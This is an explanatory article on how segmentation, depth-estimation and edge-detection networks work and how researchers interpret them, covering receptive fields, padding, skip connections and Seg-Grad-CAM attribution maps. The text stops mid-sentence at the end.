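# What pixel-prediction networks learn: interpreting segmentation, depth and edge-detection models

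## How pixel-prediction networks work and why they are hard to interpret

Dense prediction is the family of computer-vision tasks in which a neural network outputs a value or label for every pixel of an image, whereas an ordinary image classifier gives one answer for the whole image. *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (Minaee, Boykov and colleagues, 2020) mentions uses including outlining tumours in medical scans and identifying drivable surfaces for autonomous vehicles. Dense-prediction networks have become very accurate, but interpretability research, which tries to find out how they arrive at their answers, has moved more slowly.

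One photograph can illustrate all three tasks. Suppose a camera behind a windscreen takes a 512 by 1024 pixel photograph in a German town. It shows a road, a parked car twenty metres ahead, a pedestrian on the pavement, house fronts, a tree and a strip of sky. It resembles the images in Cityscapes, a widely used collection recorded in 50 cities, most of them German (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*).

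Semantic segmentation gives each pixel one class from a fixed list. The Cityscapes benchmark scores 19 classes, such as road, car, person and sky. People make the correct labels by drawing polygons over each image, which Cordts and colleagues report took more than an hour and a half per image on average. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so even the correct labels are slightly uncertain.

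Depth estimation from a single image gives each pixel a distance from the camera. The problem has no unique solution. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) point out in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given picture, and that an ordinary room and a dollhouse can look alike. A network therefore has to rely on cues, which are properties of the image that carry information about depth, such as converging lines, the familiar size of a car, an object's position in the frame, and haze. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, credit Eigen and colleagues with starting the modern era of the field.

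Edge detection gives each pixel a number for how likely it is to lie on a boundary. Deciding what counts as a boundary takes judgement. The joints between paving stones are sharp changes in brightness, but a person outlining the street scene may well leave them out. Five people therefore annotated each of the 500 images in BSDS500, the usual benchmark.

### From pixels to feature maps and back

The network receives the photograph as an array of numbers with 512 rows, 1024 columns and three channels for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over this array. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 by 3 filter whose rows are all −1, 0, 1, applied to brightness alone, gives 0 over an even patch of sky because the products cancel. Where a dark house front (brightness 50) meets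 the sky (brightness 200) on its right, the filter gives 3 × (200 − 50) = 450, so it responds to vertical dark-to-light borders. In a real network, the weights are set by training rather than chosen by hand.

Applying one filter at every position produces one channel, or unit, of a new array called a feature map. A layer has many filters, often hundreds, and produces one unit for each. The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the resulting channels to the next convolution. Later units can therefore respond to combinations of earlier ones.

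The common version of pooling halves the map's height and width by dividing it into blocks of 2 by 2 numbers and keeping only the largest number in each, so a block containing 1, 7, 3 and 2 becomes 7. After five rounds of pooling, the street photograph has become a grid of 16 by 32 cells, each standing for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A cell's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it, is much larger than that block because every convolution also uses neighbouring values. Pooling reduces computation and lets each cell draw on more of the image, but it loses precise location.

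Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, write all of these operations in one form:

$$y(i, j) = f\big(\text{all } x(s \cdot i + a,\; s \cdot j + b) \text{ with } a \text{ and } b \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } k-1\big)$$

Here *x* is the input map, *y* is the output map, *i* and *j* are the row and column of a cell, *k* is the width of the window, and *s* is the stride, the number of cells the window moves at each step. The function *f* is a weighted sum for convolution and a maximum for max pooling. It receives the contents of the window but not their coordinates, so it treats the same patch of asphalt the same way on the left and right of the picture, at least away from the borders.

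Upsampling increases resolution. Bilinear interpolation computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones, with closer neighbours counting for more. A network can also learn the upsampling weights during training.

These parts are enough to build a fully convolutional network (FCN), which Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) made by converting existing image classifiers. A classifier such as VGG16 ends in layers that collapse the whole map into one list of class scores. The conversion treats those layers as convolutions too, so they slide over a larger image and give a list of scores at every cell. The street photograph gets 16 by 32 cells with 19 scores each. Upsampling by a factor of 32 restores the full size, but the parked car comes out as a rounded blob.

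The remedy is the skip connection, a direct path that carries a feature map from the shrinking part of the network, the encoder, to the stage of the same resolution in the growing part, the decoder. In the FCN it works like this:

1. The network upsamples the 16 by 32 grid of scores to 32 by 64.
2. A small convolution computes a second set of class scores from the encoder map that already has 32 by 64 cells, and the network adds the two sets.
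3. The same happens once more at 64 by 128 cells.
4. A last upsampling by a factor of 8 gives 512 by 1024 pixels, and each pixel takes the class with the highest score.

Shelhamer and colleagues measured the gain from skips on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Mean intersection over union, an overlap score defined below, rose from 63.6 without skips to 65.0 with one and 65.5 with two. The shallower layers refine the deepest layer's prediction but predict poorly on their own. When the researchers cut the network off at those layers, it scored 22.4 and 9.2.

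SegNet and U-Net keep the encoder and decoder but change what passes between them. *SegNet* (Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla, 2015) passes positions instead of feature values. Its encoder records which of the four positions in each pooling block held the largest number, which takes two bits. The decoder puts its values back at those positions, leaves zeros elsewhere, and then fills the gaps with learned convolutions. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), designed for microscope images, copies whole encoder maps to the decoder, stacks them on the upsampled maps as extra channels, and runs further convolutions over the stack.

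This difference makes the FCN easier to analyze. A pixel's final score in the FCN is the sum of contributions from three depths, and a researcher can read off each one. In U-Net, the convolutions and nonlinearities after each join mix the copied channels with the upsampled ones, so a researcher cannot separate the score by depth in this way.

Since then vision transformers have largely replaced convolutional encoders, at least in depth estimation. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (the street photograph would give 2,048 patches of 16 by 16 pixels) and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each list with a weighted average over all patches, near or far, using weights computed from the image itself. According to Liu and colleagues, convolutional encoders often failed to capture the large-scale layout of a scene, and an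 early transformer design for depth, the Dense Prediction Transformer, cut relative error by up to 28%. It kept a convolutional decoder, which took input from several layers of the encoder. Its successors mostly start from the weights of a foundation model such as DINOv2, a large network pretrained on broad image data. Transformers are now used in segmentation too, as Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) note in their survey *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*. Attention helps interpretation because researchers can inspect its weights, but it also makes interpretation harder because any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, by an amount that changes from image to image.

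### How researchers score the answers

Five scores recur in the literature.

| Score | Task | Calculation | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intersection over union (mean IoU) | Segmentation | For each class, the pixels where prediction and truth both have the class, divided by the pixels where at least one of them has it; then the average over classes | 1 (or 100) |
| Dice | Segmentation, especially medical | Twice the shared pixels, divided by predicted pixels plus true pixels | 1 |
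| Absolute relative error | Depth | Size of the error divided by the true depth, averaged over pixels | 0 |
| Delta-1 share | Depth | Share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth | 1 |
| Edge F-score | Edges | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a small tolerance for position | 1 |

For a single class, with TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels,

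$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose a crop of 10 by 10 pixels shows a road and a distant car that covers 8 pixels. The network labels 8 pixels as car, but they are shifted slightly, so only 6 of them are right. Then TP is 6, FP is 2 and FN is 2, and the IoU for the car is 6/10 = 0.60. Dice gives the same prediction a higher score, 12/16 = 0.75. For the road, TP is 90, FP is 2 and FN is 2, so the IoU is 90/94, or about 0.96. The mean IoU over both classes is 0.78. Plain accuracy is 96%, since only 4 of the 100 pixels are wrong, which is why hardly anyone relies on it when the classes differ so much in size.

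A network can score very well on mean IoU even when its outlines are poor. Shelhamer and colleagues shrank the correct labels by a factor of 8, enlarged them again and scored the result as a prediction. It got 96.4%, and shrinking by a factor of 32 still gave 86.1%. Predictions based only on position in the frame can also get a low but nonzero score. Cordts and colleagues ignored the photograph and gave each pixel the label most common at that position in the training images, which scored about 10%.

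If a depth network predicts 24 metres for the parked car at 20 metres, the relative error is 0.2, and the prediction counts towards the delta-1 share because 24/20 is 1.2, below the limit of 1.25. A prediction of 26 metres does not count. Researchers often rescale the predictions before scoring them. In their comparison of recent models, Liu and colleagues first fit a scale and a shift that bring each predicted depth map as close as possible to the truth. A good score after this step shows that the relative layout is right, but not that the distances in metres are. Overall scale is a large part of the difficulty. When Eigen and colleagues corrected only each prediction's average log depth, the error on indoor scenes fell from 0.28 to 0.22.

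The edge F-score combines precision *P*, the share of predicted edge pixels that match a human-drawn edge, with recall *R*, the share of drawn edge pixels that the network found:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With precision 0.9 and recall 0.6, the F-score is 0.72. Predicted edge pixels don't have to coincide exactly with labelled ones. Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who scored the outlines of their segmentations the same way, allowed a distance of 0.75% of the image diagonal, which would be nearly nine pixels in the street photograph. An edge network outputs a confidence for each pixel, so someone also has to choose the threshold above which a pixel counts as an edge. ODS uses one threshold for the whole dataset, and OIS uses the best one for each image. On BSDS500, *SRN* (2018) gives ODS scores of 0.590 for Canny, a classical method without learning, and 0.780 for HED, the neural network from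 *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (2015). It lists a human score of 0.800, which is well below 1 because people disagree about edges.

### Why the answers are hard to explain

Explaining an image classifier usually means explaining one number, the score of the winning class. The street photograph has 524,288 pixels, and a segmentation network scores each of them for 19 classes, which makes 9,961,472 scores. Each score could have its own attribution map, a heatmap of how much each part of the input contributed to it. Gipiškis and colleagues consider the map for a single pixel of little use, since a person would have to go through thousands of them for one object. The usual solution is to add up the raw scores of one class over a chosen set of pixels and explain the total.

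Summing the scores over a set of pixels makes the problem tractable, but the researcher has to choose the set. It could be every pixel labelled as car, only the outline of the car, or only the pixels that the network got wrong, and the three resulting maps may look quite different even if none is wrong. Contributions can also cancel in the sum. If a patch of road raises the car score on the bonnet and lowers it by the same amount around the wheels, a map based on the gradient of the total shows nothing at that patch.

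Researchers also don't agree on what a good explanation would look like. When a classifier labels an image "dog", a map concentrated on the dog is at least a reasonable candidate. For segmentation, Gipiškis and colleagues raise questions that no dataset contains the answers to: whether the map for an object should cover its whole area or only its boundary, whether the most important pixels might lie outside the object, and what to expect when the outline is right but the class is wrong.

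The outputs are also not independent, so half a million pixel labels provide far fewer than half a million separate pieces of evidence about what the network does. SegNet's last step classifies each pixel separately, as Badrinarayanan and colleagues state, but the features it uses come from heavily overlapping regions. In the FCN built on VGG16, a cell of the coarsest grid has a receptive field 404 pixels wide, and its neighbour's is shifted by only 32, so the two share 92% of their columns.

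In depth networks the training objective itself can tie pixels together. Eigen and colleagues trained theirs with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 - \frac{\lambda}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between predicted and true log depth at pixel *i*, *n* is the number of pixels and λ is 0.5. Consider just two pixels. If both are off by +0.1, the loss is 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. If one is off by +0.1 and the other by −0.1, the second term vanishes and the loss is 0.01, twice as much for errors of the same size. Training of this kind rewards a consistent scene over individually correct pixels. The depth predicted for the parked car may then be what it is because of the depth predicted for the road beneath it, and an explanation that treats the car alone will miss this.

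Skip connections further complicate interpretation because they let information reach the output by several routes at once. A study of the deepest encoder map therefore misses whatever travels along the skips. The routes also seem to carry different things. Badrinarayanan and colleagues trained a small FCN-style network on road scenes with and without the encoder maps that the skips add. Without them, mean IoU fell from 47.3 to 44.1, while the F-score for outlines fell from 38.1 to 32.0, a much larger relative loss. This suggests that the skips mainly carry contour detail, though the two networks were trained separately, and the one without skips may have learned to do other things differently. Ronneberger and colleagues also warn that parts of a network may never contribute if its starting weights are badly chosen, so a route shown in the diagram may go unused.

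A network can also label a pixel correctly because of something elsewhere in the picture. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a U-Net that detected sky mainly because of the trees next to it. How common this is depends on the network and its training. Shelhamer and colleagues blanked out parts of PASCAL images and measured mean IoU over the object classes. A normally trained network scored 84.8 on intact images, 81.0 when everything except the objects was blank, and 19.8 when the objects themselves were blank, so it relied mostly on the objects. But a network trained from the start on images with blanked-out objects reached 37.8 without ever receiving a pixel of the objects it had to label. The shape of the blanks helped, since they matched the objects, and a network given the shapes alone reached 29.1. Surroundings and shape therefore hold enough information to get many pixels right, and a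 high score does not show how much of it a given network uses. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) presents an attribution method for identifying which context most affects the labels inside a chosen object.

An explanation can look right and still be wrong. Gipiškis and colleagues report that some attribution methods behave like plain edge detectors, producing much the same map regardless of the model or its training data. These findings come from image classifiers, and in 2024 the three researchers knew of no study that had examined the limits of such methods for segmentation specifically. The problem may well be worse for segmentation, because a correct output consists of object outlines, so a map that merely traces the edges in the photograph will closely resemble it and seem convincing. An explanation should instead be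 judged by its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the network actually depends on. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing the input or an internal activation and measuring the effect on the output. For example, if the map marks a tree as the reason the network labelled a region "sky", removing the tree should change the label.

### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Interventions can take place outside the network or inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, defines behavioural interpretability as studying a model through pairs of inputs and outputs while treating it as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines the model's internal computations, meaning its activations and the weights that produce them. The distinction applies to vision models with little change.

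As Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical behaviour can work in entirely different ways. One network might recognise road by the texture of asphalt, another by its position at the bottom of the frame. The two could agree almost everywhere on photographs all taken from the same position behind a windscreen. Tilting the camera would reveal the difference, but only someone who already suspected it would think to try that.

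Most of the evidence on dense prediction is behavioural. It includes experiments with edited images, networks trained on restricted data (only outlines or only texture, for instance), and comparisons of network errors with human ones. Attribution maps support the same kind of conclusion. Many attribution methods use gradients that run back through the whole network, but they show only which inputs matter, not how the network computes its output from them. Analysis of the architecture is somewhat different because it establishes, before any training, what a network could or could not do.

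Studies of single units and studies that use probes do examine the network's internals. Probes are small models trained on a network's frozen features to test what information those features hold. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, such studies are mechanistic only if someone also intervenes on the network, because a probe may find depth information in a layer that the rest of the network never uses for depth. Switching off a unit and recording how the output changes meets this standard. So does changing a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. Even then the explanation may be partial, since Barez and colleagues caution that a computation identified this way can be one of several that together produce the same behaviour. A network with skip connections has several such routes by design.

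## What the architecture allows: receptive fields, position and skip connections

Some facts about a network hold before anyone trains it. An output pixel cannot depend on anything outside its receptive field, and no choice of weights will change that. The width of the field follows from the window sizes and strides of the layers:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field in input pixels after layer *l*, starting from $r_0 = 1$. The window of layer *l* is $k_l$ cells wide, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer *i*. The product is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring cells of the map that layer *l* receives.

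VGG-16 uses 3 by 3 convolutions with stride 1 and 2 by 2 pooling with stride 2. The first convolution widens the receptive field from 1 pixel to 3, the second widens it to 5, and pooling widens it to 6. After pooling, neighbouring cells lie two input pixels apart, so each convolution in the second stage adds 4 pixels instead of 2.

| Stage | Distance between cells | Convolutions | Field entering the stage | Field at its last convolution |
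|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 44 | 92 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 100 | 196 |

*Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* lists the same receptive field widths for its network, HED, which makes a separate edge prediction from each of the five stages. In the FCN, the last pooling layer widens the receptive field to 212 pixels. The first converted classifier layer, a 7 by 7 convolution over cells 32 pixels apart, adds another 192, for a total of 404 pixels at the coarsest grid.

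These are hard limits. Each prediction from HED's first stage depends only on a 5 by 5 pixel patch, so if a joint between paving stones and the outline of a coat look identical within that patch, the stage must give them the same score. The recursion doesn't help with a vision transformer, because attention has no such limit.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, compared a normal residual network (ResNet-50) with BagNets, versions of it with small receptive fields. They pasted photographs 32 pixels wide onto a larger blank canvas. When the task was to name the pasted object, a BagNet with a 33-pixel field did about as well as ResNet-50 (82.7% against 83.1%). When the task was to label every pixel of the pasted square with the object's class, the BagNet's mean IoU was only 30.4, against 70.1 for ResNet-50. A likely reason is that a 33-pixel field centred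 on a corner of the square covers only about a quarter of the photograph. Field width doesn't fully explain the results, though, since a BagNet with a 17-pixel field scored slightly higher, at 34.5.

### Influence within the receptive field

The recursion shows which pixels can affect a unit, but not how much each one does. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence as a derivative, the change in a unit's value per small change in an input pixel. With a single row of pixels and three layers, each with a window of three cells and all weights equal to 1, the top unit has a receptive field of seven pixels. Each pixel's influence is the number of routes from it to the unit, which is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 across the field. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 1 route and the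 central pixel has 49.

With more layers the counts approach a Gaussian, or bell curve, for the same reason that the totals of many dice do. For *n* layers with equal weights and windows of width *k*, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Thirty layers of 3 by 3 convolutions have a theoretical receptive field 61 pixels wide. The influence of input pixels on the output has a standard deviation of about 4.5 pixels, so the effective field, measured as two standard deviations to either side, is only 18 pixels wide. Quadrupling the depth to 120 layers widens the theoretical field to 241 pixels but only doubles the effective field, to 36 pixels.

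The proof covers only networks without nonlinearities. To extend it to the usual nonlinearity, Luo and colleagues had to assume that its effects are independent of the weights. In their simulations, the effective width grew with depth to the power of 0.56, close to the 0.5 the theory predicts. Subsampling enlarges the effective field, as does dilated convolution, which spaces out the cells of its window to cover a wider area. The short skip connections inside residual networks, which add a block's input to its output, shrink the field because some routes bypass the convolutions and never spread sideways.

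Training enlarges the effective receptive field, but it remains much smaller than the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide to segment street scenes from the CamVid dataset. The effective field's diameter grew from about 100 pixels to about 150, so after training it covered roughly 7% of the theoretical field's area.

These figures describe average responses to small changes. Replacing a whole region of a photograph is a far larger change, and a distant object may still decide a pixel's label in a particular image. The narrow effective field is a good reason to expect the network to rely mostly on nearby evidence, but we can rule out a pixel's influence from the architecture only if it lies outside the theoretical field.

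### Position from padding

Convolutions receive no coordinates, but zero padding at the border gives a convolutional network some information about where in the image a patch lies. Most networks add these zeros where the filter window extends past the last pixel, so that the output keeps the size of the input. On a white image with every pixel equal to 1, a 3 by 3 filter of ones gives 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. Each later layer mixes these values with their neighbours, which carries the signal further inward. By the last convolution of VGG-16, receptive fields extend 98 pixels to each side, so the border is within reach of nearly every cell in an image 224 pixels wide.

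Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, used a probe to look for this signal. They froze VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks trained to classify photographs, and trained a single 3 by 3 convolution, without padding, on their feature maps to output the same left-to-right ramp for every image. They scored the result by rank correlation, where 1 means all positions are in the right order. The probe scored 0.01 on raw pixels, 0.74 on VGG16 features and 0.93 on ResNet features. On black images it still scored 0.75 and 0.99 for the two networks, so the signal cannot have come from the objects in the photographs.

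Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.38, but the weights had been trained with padding, so removing it disturbed every later feature map. Islam and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled comparison, training a small classifier separately for each type of padding before applying the probe. The probe scored 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 when the padding repeated pixels from the opposite side of the image, about 0.21 when it mirrored or repeated the nearest pixels, and 0.20 with no padding.

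It is harder to establish whether segmentation benefits from this information. In the 2020 study, Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch to segment PASCAL VOC images, and mean IoU was 23.1 with padding and 12.3 without. But removing padding also shrinks the feature maps, and the later canvas experiments show how much that matters. On a black canvas, a related network scored 64.1 with padding and 9.2 without, but 61.9 without padding once Islam and colleagues enlarged the shrunken maps to their normal size. Nearly all of the loss had come from resolution. A black canvas also supplies zeros, so the white canvas is the fairer test of position. There the network scored 58.6 with padding and 49.2 without it at matched resolution. Padding helped, though probably by much less than the first experiment suggested.

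Training for segmentation also seems to strengthen the signal. The probe scored 0.98 on a VGG16 trained to segment, compared with 0.74 on the one trained to classify. A probe cannot show that the network uses this information when it labels pixels.

### Inside or outside a closed curve

A network may have a large enough receptive field and enough units for a task and still not learn it. *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih and colleagues, 2021) studies this gap using a task with an exact answer. Each image is a small black-and-white grid containing one closed curve that never crosses or touches itself, and the network has to label each pixel that isn't on the curve as inside or outside. The images have no textures or object classes to help, and a pixel's surroundings don't determine its label, since the same empty patch can lie inside one curve and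 outside another. A 32 by 32 image can hold more than $10^{47}$ different curves, which is far too many to memorise.

The study first proves that a feed-forward network of practical size can solve the task for every curve. The proof uses an old rule from computer graphics: draw a ray from the pixel to the border and count how often it crosses the curve. An odd count means inside. For an image *N* pixels wide, the network works as follows:

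1. At each position, a unit outputs 1 if that pixel and the pixel directly below it are both on the curve, and 0 otherwise. With pixel values of 0 and 1, it adds the two, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0.
2. Dilated convolutions add up these outputs along the row, from each pixel to the right-hand border. The first adds neighbours in pairs, the second adds pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 N$ layers.
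3. A layer of 3*N*/2 units and a weighted sum turn the total into 1 if it is even (outside) and 0 if it is odd (inside).

Step 1 compares two rows because a ray can touch the curve without crossing it. If the curve comes down to the ray and turns back up, neither end continues below the ray, and the count is 0. If it comes up from below and turns back down, both ends do, and the count is 2. A true crossing gives an odd count. For the 42-pixel images used in most of the experiments, the method needs six dilated layers and 63 units for the parity step.

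A recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly, can also solve the task with just one 3 by 3 filter. It starts with the border labelled "outside", spreads the label by one pixel at each step and erases it wherever it meets the curve.

Villalobos and colleagues then trained networks on examples. They generated three families of curves: Polar (straight lines joining up to 24 points around a centre), Spiral, and Digs (rectangles with slots cut into them). Each family had 95,000 training images, and an image counted as correct only if every pixel was right. U-Net, a dilated network and a two-layer recurrent network all came close to 100% on new curves from the family used in training, but failed on the other families. Training on Polar and Spiral together did not fix this, and it lowered the dilated network's accuracy on those two families by more than 6 percentage points. DeepLabv3+,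 a strong segmentation network pretrained on photographs, did no better. After its last layer was trained further on Polar and Spiral curves, it got 36.58% of images right on those families and 2.18% on Digs.

To see what the dilated network had learned instead, the researchers collected the nine images that activated each unit most. One unit in the second layer responded to close parallel lines, and one in the sixth responded to the gap at the centre of a spiral. The units seemed to detect typical features of the training curves, which works only on curves from the same family. Nobody switched these units off to confirm their role, but the failures on new families fit this interpretation well.

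The recurrent network's error was easier to see. It spread the "outside" label from the curve as well as from the border, and the label did not stop at the curve. When trained instead on random curves in images of only 18 by 18 pixels, which need fewer steps, the same network spread the label from the border and stopped at the curve. It got at least 80% of the 42-pixel images right in all three families, whereas training on large images of the same random curves had given less than 40% on Spiral and Digs.

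Another network had windows as wide as the image, as the ray method requires, but it did badly even on its training images, so its optimisation had failed. U-Net's optimisation succeeded, but the solution it produced was too narrow. An analysis of the architecture would have predicted neither result. Villalobos and colleagues leave open whether any training method would produce the general solution in feed-forward networks.

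### What skip connections contribute

The simplest way to study a skip connection is to train the network without it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook with working code, does this on synthetic images of small circles and squares. Two small networks, each trained for 200 passes over the data, reached a mean IoU of 0.870 without skips and 0.943 with them. Pixel accuracy rose only from 98.1% to 99.5%. Without skips, the IoU was 0.984 for background, 0.891 for squares and 0.736 for circles, so limiting the decoder to quarter-resolution maps hurt segmentation of the small shapes most.

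The common explanation is that the encoder supplies the "what" and the skip connections supply the "where". *A hybrid electromechanical phase-field and deep learning framework for predicting fracture* (2025), which uses a U-Net to outline cracks, uses the same terms, saying that downsampling loses spatial detail while gaining semantic information, and that the skips restore the detail.

Edge detection depends heavily on exact location, and *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* reports that an FCN variant with a finest stride of 8 pixels scored 0.697 on BSDS500, while one with a stride of 2 scored 0.738. In the road-scene comparison by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, removing the skipped maps hurt outlines more than regions. Skips also seem to matter more when the bottleneck loses more information. In *TopoU-Net* (2026), which applies the U-Net design to graphs instead of images, removing the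 skips lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points on three datasets where the bottleneck kept less than 1% of the original size. The drop was smaller where compression was mild.

Other results fit this account less well. If "where" means position in the frame, the deep layers hold plenty of it. When Islam and colleagues applied their probe to one stage of VGG16 at a time, the score rose from 0.10 at the first stage to 0.66 at the fifth. The account holds only if "where" means the exact course of a contour. Even that definition is too narrow for the U-Net in *AI4Plasma I* (2026), which predicts physical quantities at every point of a plasma chamber. Removing its skips raised the error with 25, 200 and 780 training examples. The error in electron density grew in the transition regions and also in the bulk of the plasma, where skips that only sharpened boundaries should have made little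 difference.

In medical images, the highest-resolution skip can be harmful, although the account also implies that it should be the most valuable because it carries the finest detail. Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, found that U-Net beat a version without any skips, but that removing only the highest-resolution skip was better still. The improvement reached 10% on data like the training data and 13% on data from a different source. A plausible reason is that the finest features also carry incidental properties of the image, such as contrast or staining, that differ between laboratories.

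Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Narrowing the semantic gaps in U-Net with learnable skip connections*, compared versions of U-Net with different skips and got a different ranking on each of three medical datasets. For skin lesions, U-Net without its topmost skip did best. For abdominal scans, the version with only the lowest-resolution skip beat every other version they tried, including the complete U-Net. For colon tissue, the version with no skips was about as good as the complete one. *UCTransNet* (2021), an earlier analysis of the same kind, also found that skips mattered little for colon tissue, but on MoNuSeg, a dataset of cell nucleus images, the version without skips was worst on almost every measure.

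The contributions of separate skips do not simply add up. *TRUST* (2025) removed skips step by step from a U-Net with transformer components that reconstructs images. In the example it shows, structural similarity to the true image (1 is perfect) was 0.86 with all skips, 0.61 without the first, 0.30 without the first two and 0.65 with none, so removing two did more damage than removing all of them. A single example may be unrepresentative, but this one suggests that a single removal is not a reliable measure of a skip's value.

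Skip connections also make networks easier to train. In *The Importance of Skip Connections in Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Drozdzal, Vorontsov and colleagues (2016) trained a very deep network with long skips from encoder to decoder and short skips within its blocks, using electron-microscope images of fly nerve tissue. The validation loss, where lower is better, was 0.162 with both kinds of skip, 0.202 without the long ones and 0.188 without the short ones. With neither, the network could not learn. In networks with only long skips, the weights of the outer layers kept changing during training while those of the middle layers hardly changed, because the long skips gave the training signal a shortcut to the outer layers.

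*Energy Efficient Lung Tumor Segmentation with a modified CBAM ENet Skip Model* (2026) describes a similar effect. Without skip connections, performance stalled for the first 100 passes over the data and then jumped, but with them it never stalled. The paper attributes the stall to the encoder having to learn good features before the decoder can use them.

Most skip ablations compare separately trained networks, so a lower score may mean either that the decoder lacked information or that the encoder learned worse features. Telling these apart would require intervening on a trained network, such as by replacing the maps in one skip connection with those from another image and recording which parts of the output change.

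## Attribution maps: which pixels a prediction depends on

Only pixels inside the receptive field can affect a prediction. An attribution map estimates which of them do, for one image and one trained network. Most maps for segmentation come from gradients, which are quick to compute. Covering up parts of the image and recording how the output changes is slower but tests dependence more directly.

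### Grad-CAM for a chosen set of pixels

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a popular method for image classifiers. It takes the feature maps of one layer, gives each channel a single weight according to how strongly it affects the class score, and adds up the weighted channels:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^k_c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^k_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

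$A^k$ is channel *k* of the layer, $A^k_{uv}$ is its value at row *u* and column *v*, and *N* is the number of cells in the channel. $y^c$ is the score for class *c* before the network converts scores to probabilities. The derivative is the rate at which this score changes as one cell's value increases, and the weight $\alpha^k_c$ is the average of this derivative over all cells in the channel. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap $L^c$ shows only evidence in favour of the class.

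A segmentation network has no single $y^c$, so Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, replaced it with a sum over a chosen set of pixels *M*:

$$y^c = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y^c_{ij}$$

Here $y^c_{ij}$ is the score for class *c* at output pixel (*i*, *j*). *M* can contain one pixel, the pixels of one car, or every pixel in the image. The rest of the formula stays the same, and the result is Seg-Grad-CAM.

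Suppose a photograph shows one car at the far left and another at the far right. The chosen layer has a single row of four cells and two channels, one that responds to wheels and one to bare asphalt. *M* contains only the pixels of the right-hand car.

| | Cell 1 (left car) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (right car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel channel, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wheel channel, gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
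| Asphalt channel, activation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Asphalt channel, gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The wheel channel's weight is 2/4 = 0.5 and the asphalt channel's is −1/4 = −0.25. Cells 1 and 4 each get 0.5 × 4 = 2. Cells 2 and 3 get −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The map highlights both cars equally, even though a small change at the left-hand car, where the gradient is zero, would not affect the right-hand car's score.

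Averaging the gradients discards the location information they contain. Vinogradova and colleagues noticed that their map can even extend beyond the chosen pixel's receptive field, so it can highlight regions that cannot affect that pixel's prediction.

This weakens one of their more interesting results. They trained a U-Net on Cityscapes and set *M* to every pixel of a street scene. The map for "sky" was brightest on a tree, and they suggest that trees may help the network predict sky. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a U-Net that detects sky because of nearby trees, and it appears to be this one. But a channel that responds to both treetops and sky would make the tree bright on the map even if the tree contributed nothing to the prediction, and the original paper doesn't report testing this by removing the tree.

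An attribution map also depends on the layer used to compute it. Vinogradova and colleagues found the U-Net's bottleneck, the end of its encoder, the most informative. Maps from the first layers looked like edge drawings, and maps from successive decoder layers looked increasingly like the output. A map from the last decoder layers would therefore look convincing but explain almost nothing, because it is nearly a copy of the output.

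### Keeping the location

The obvious repair is to skip the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

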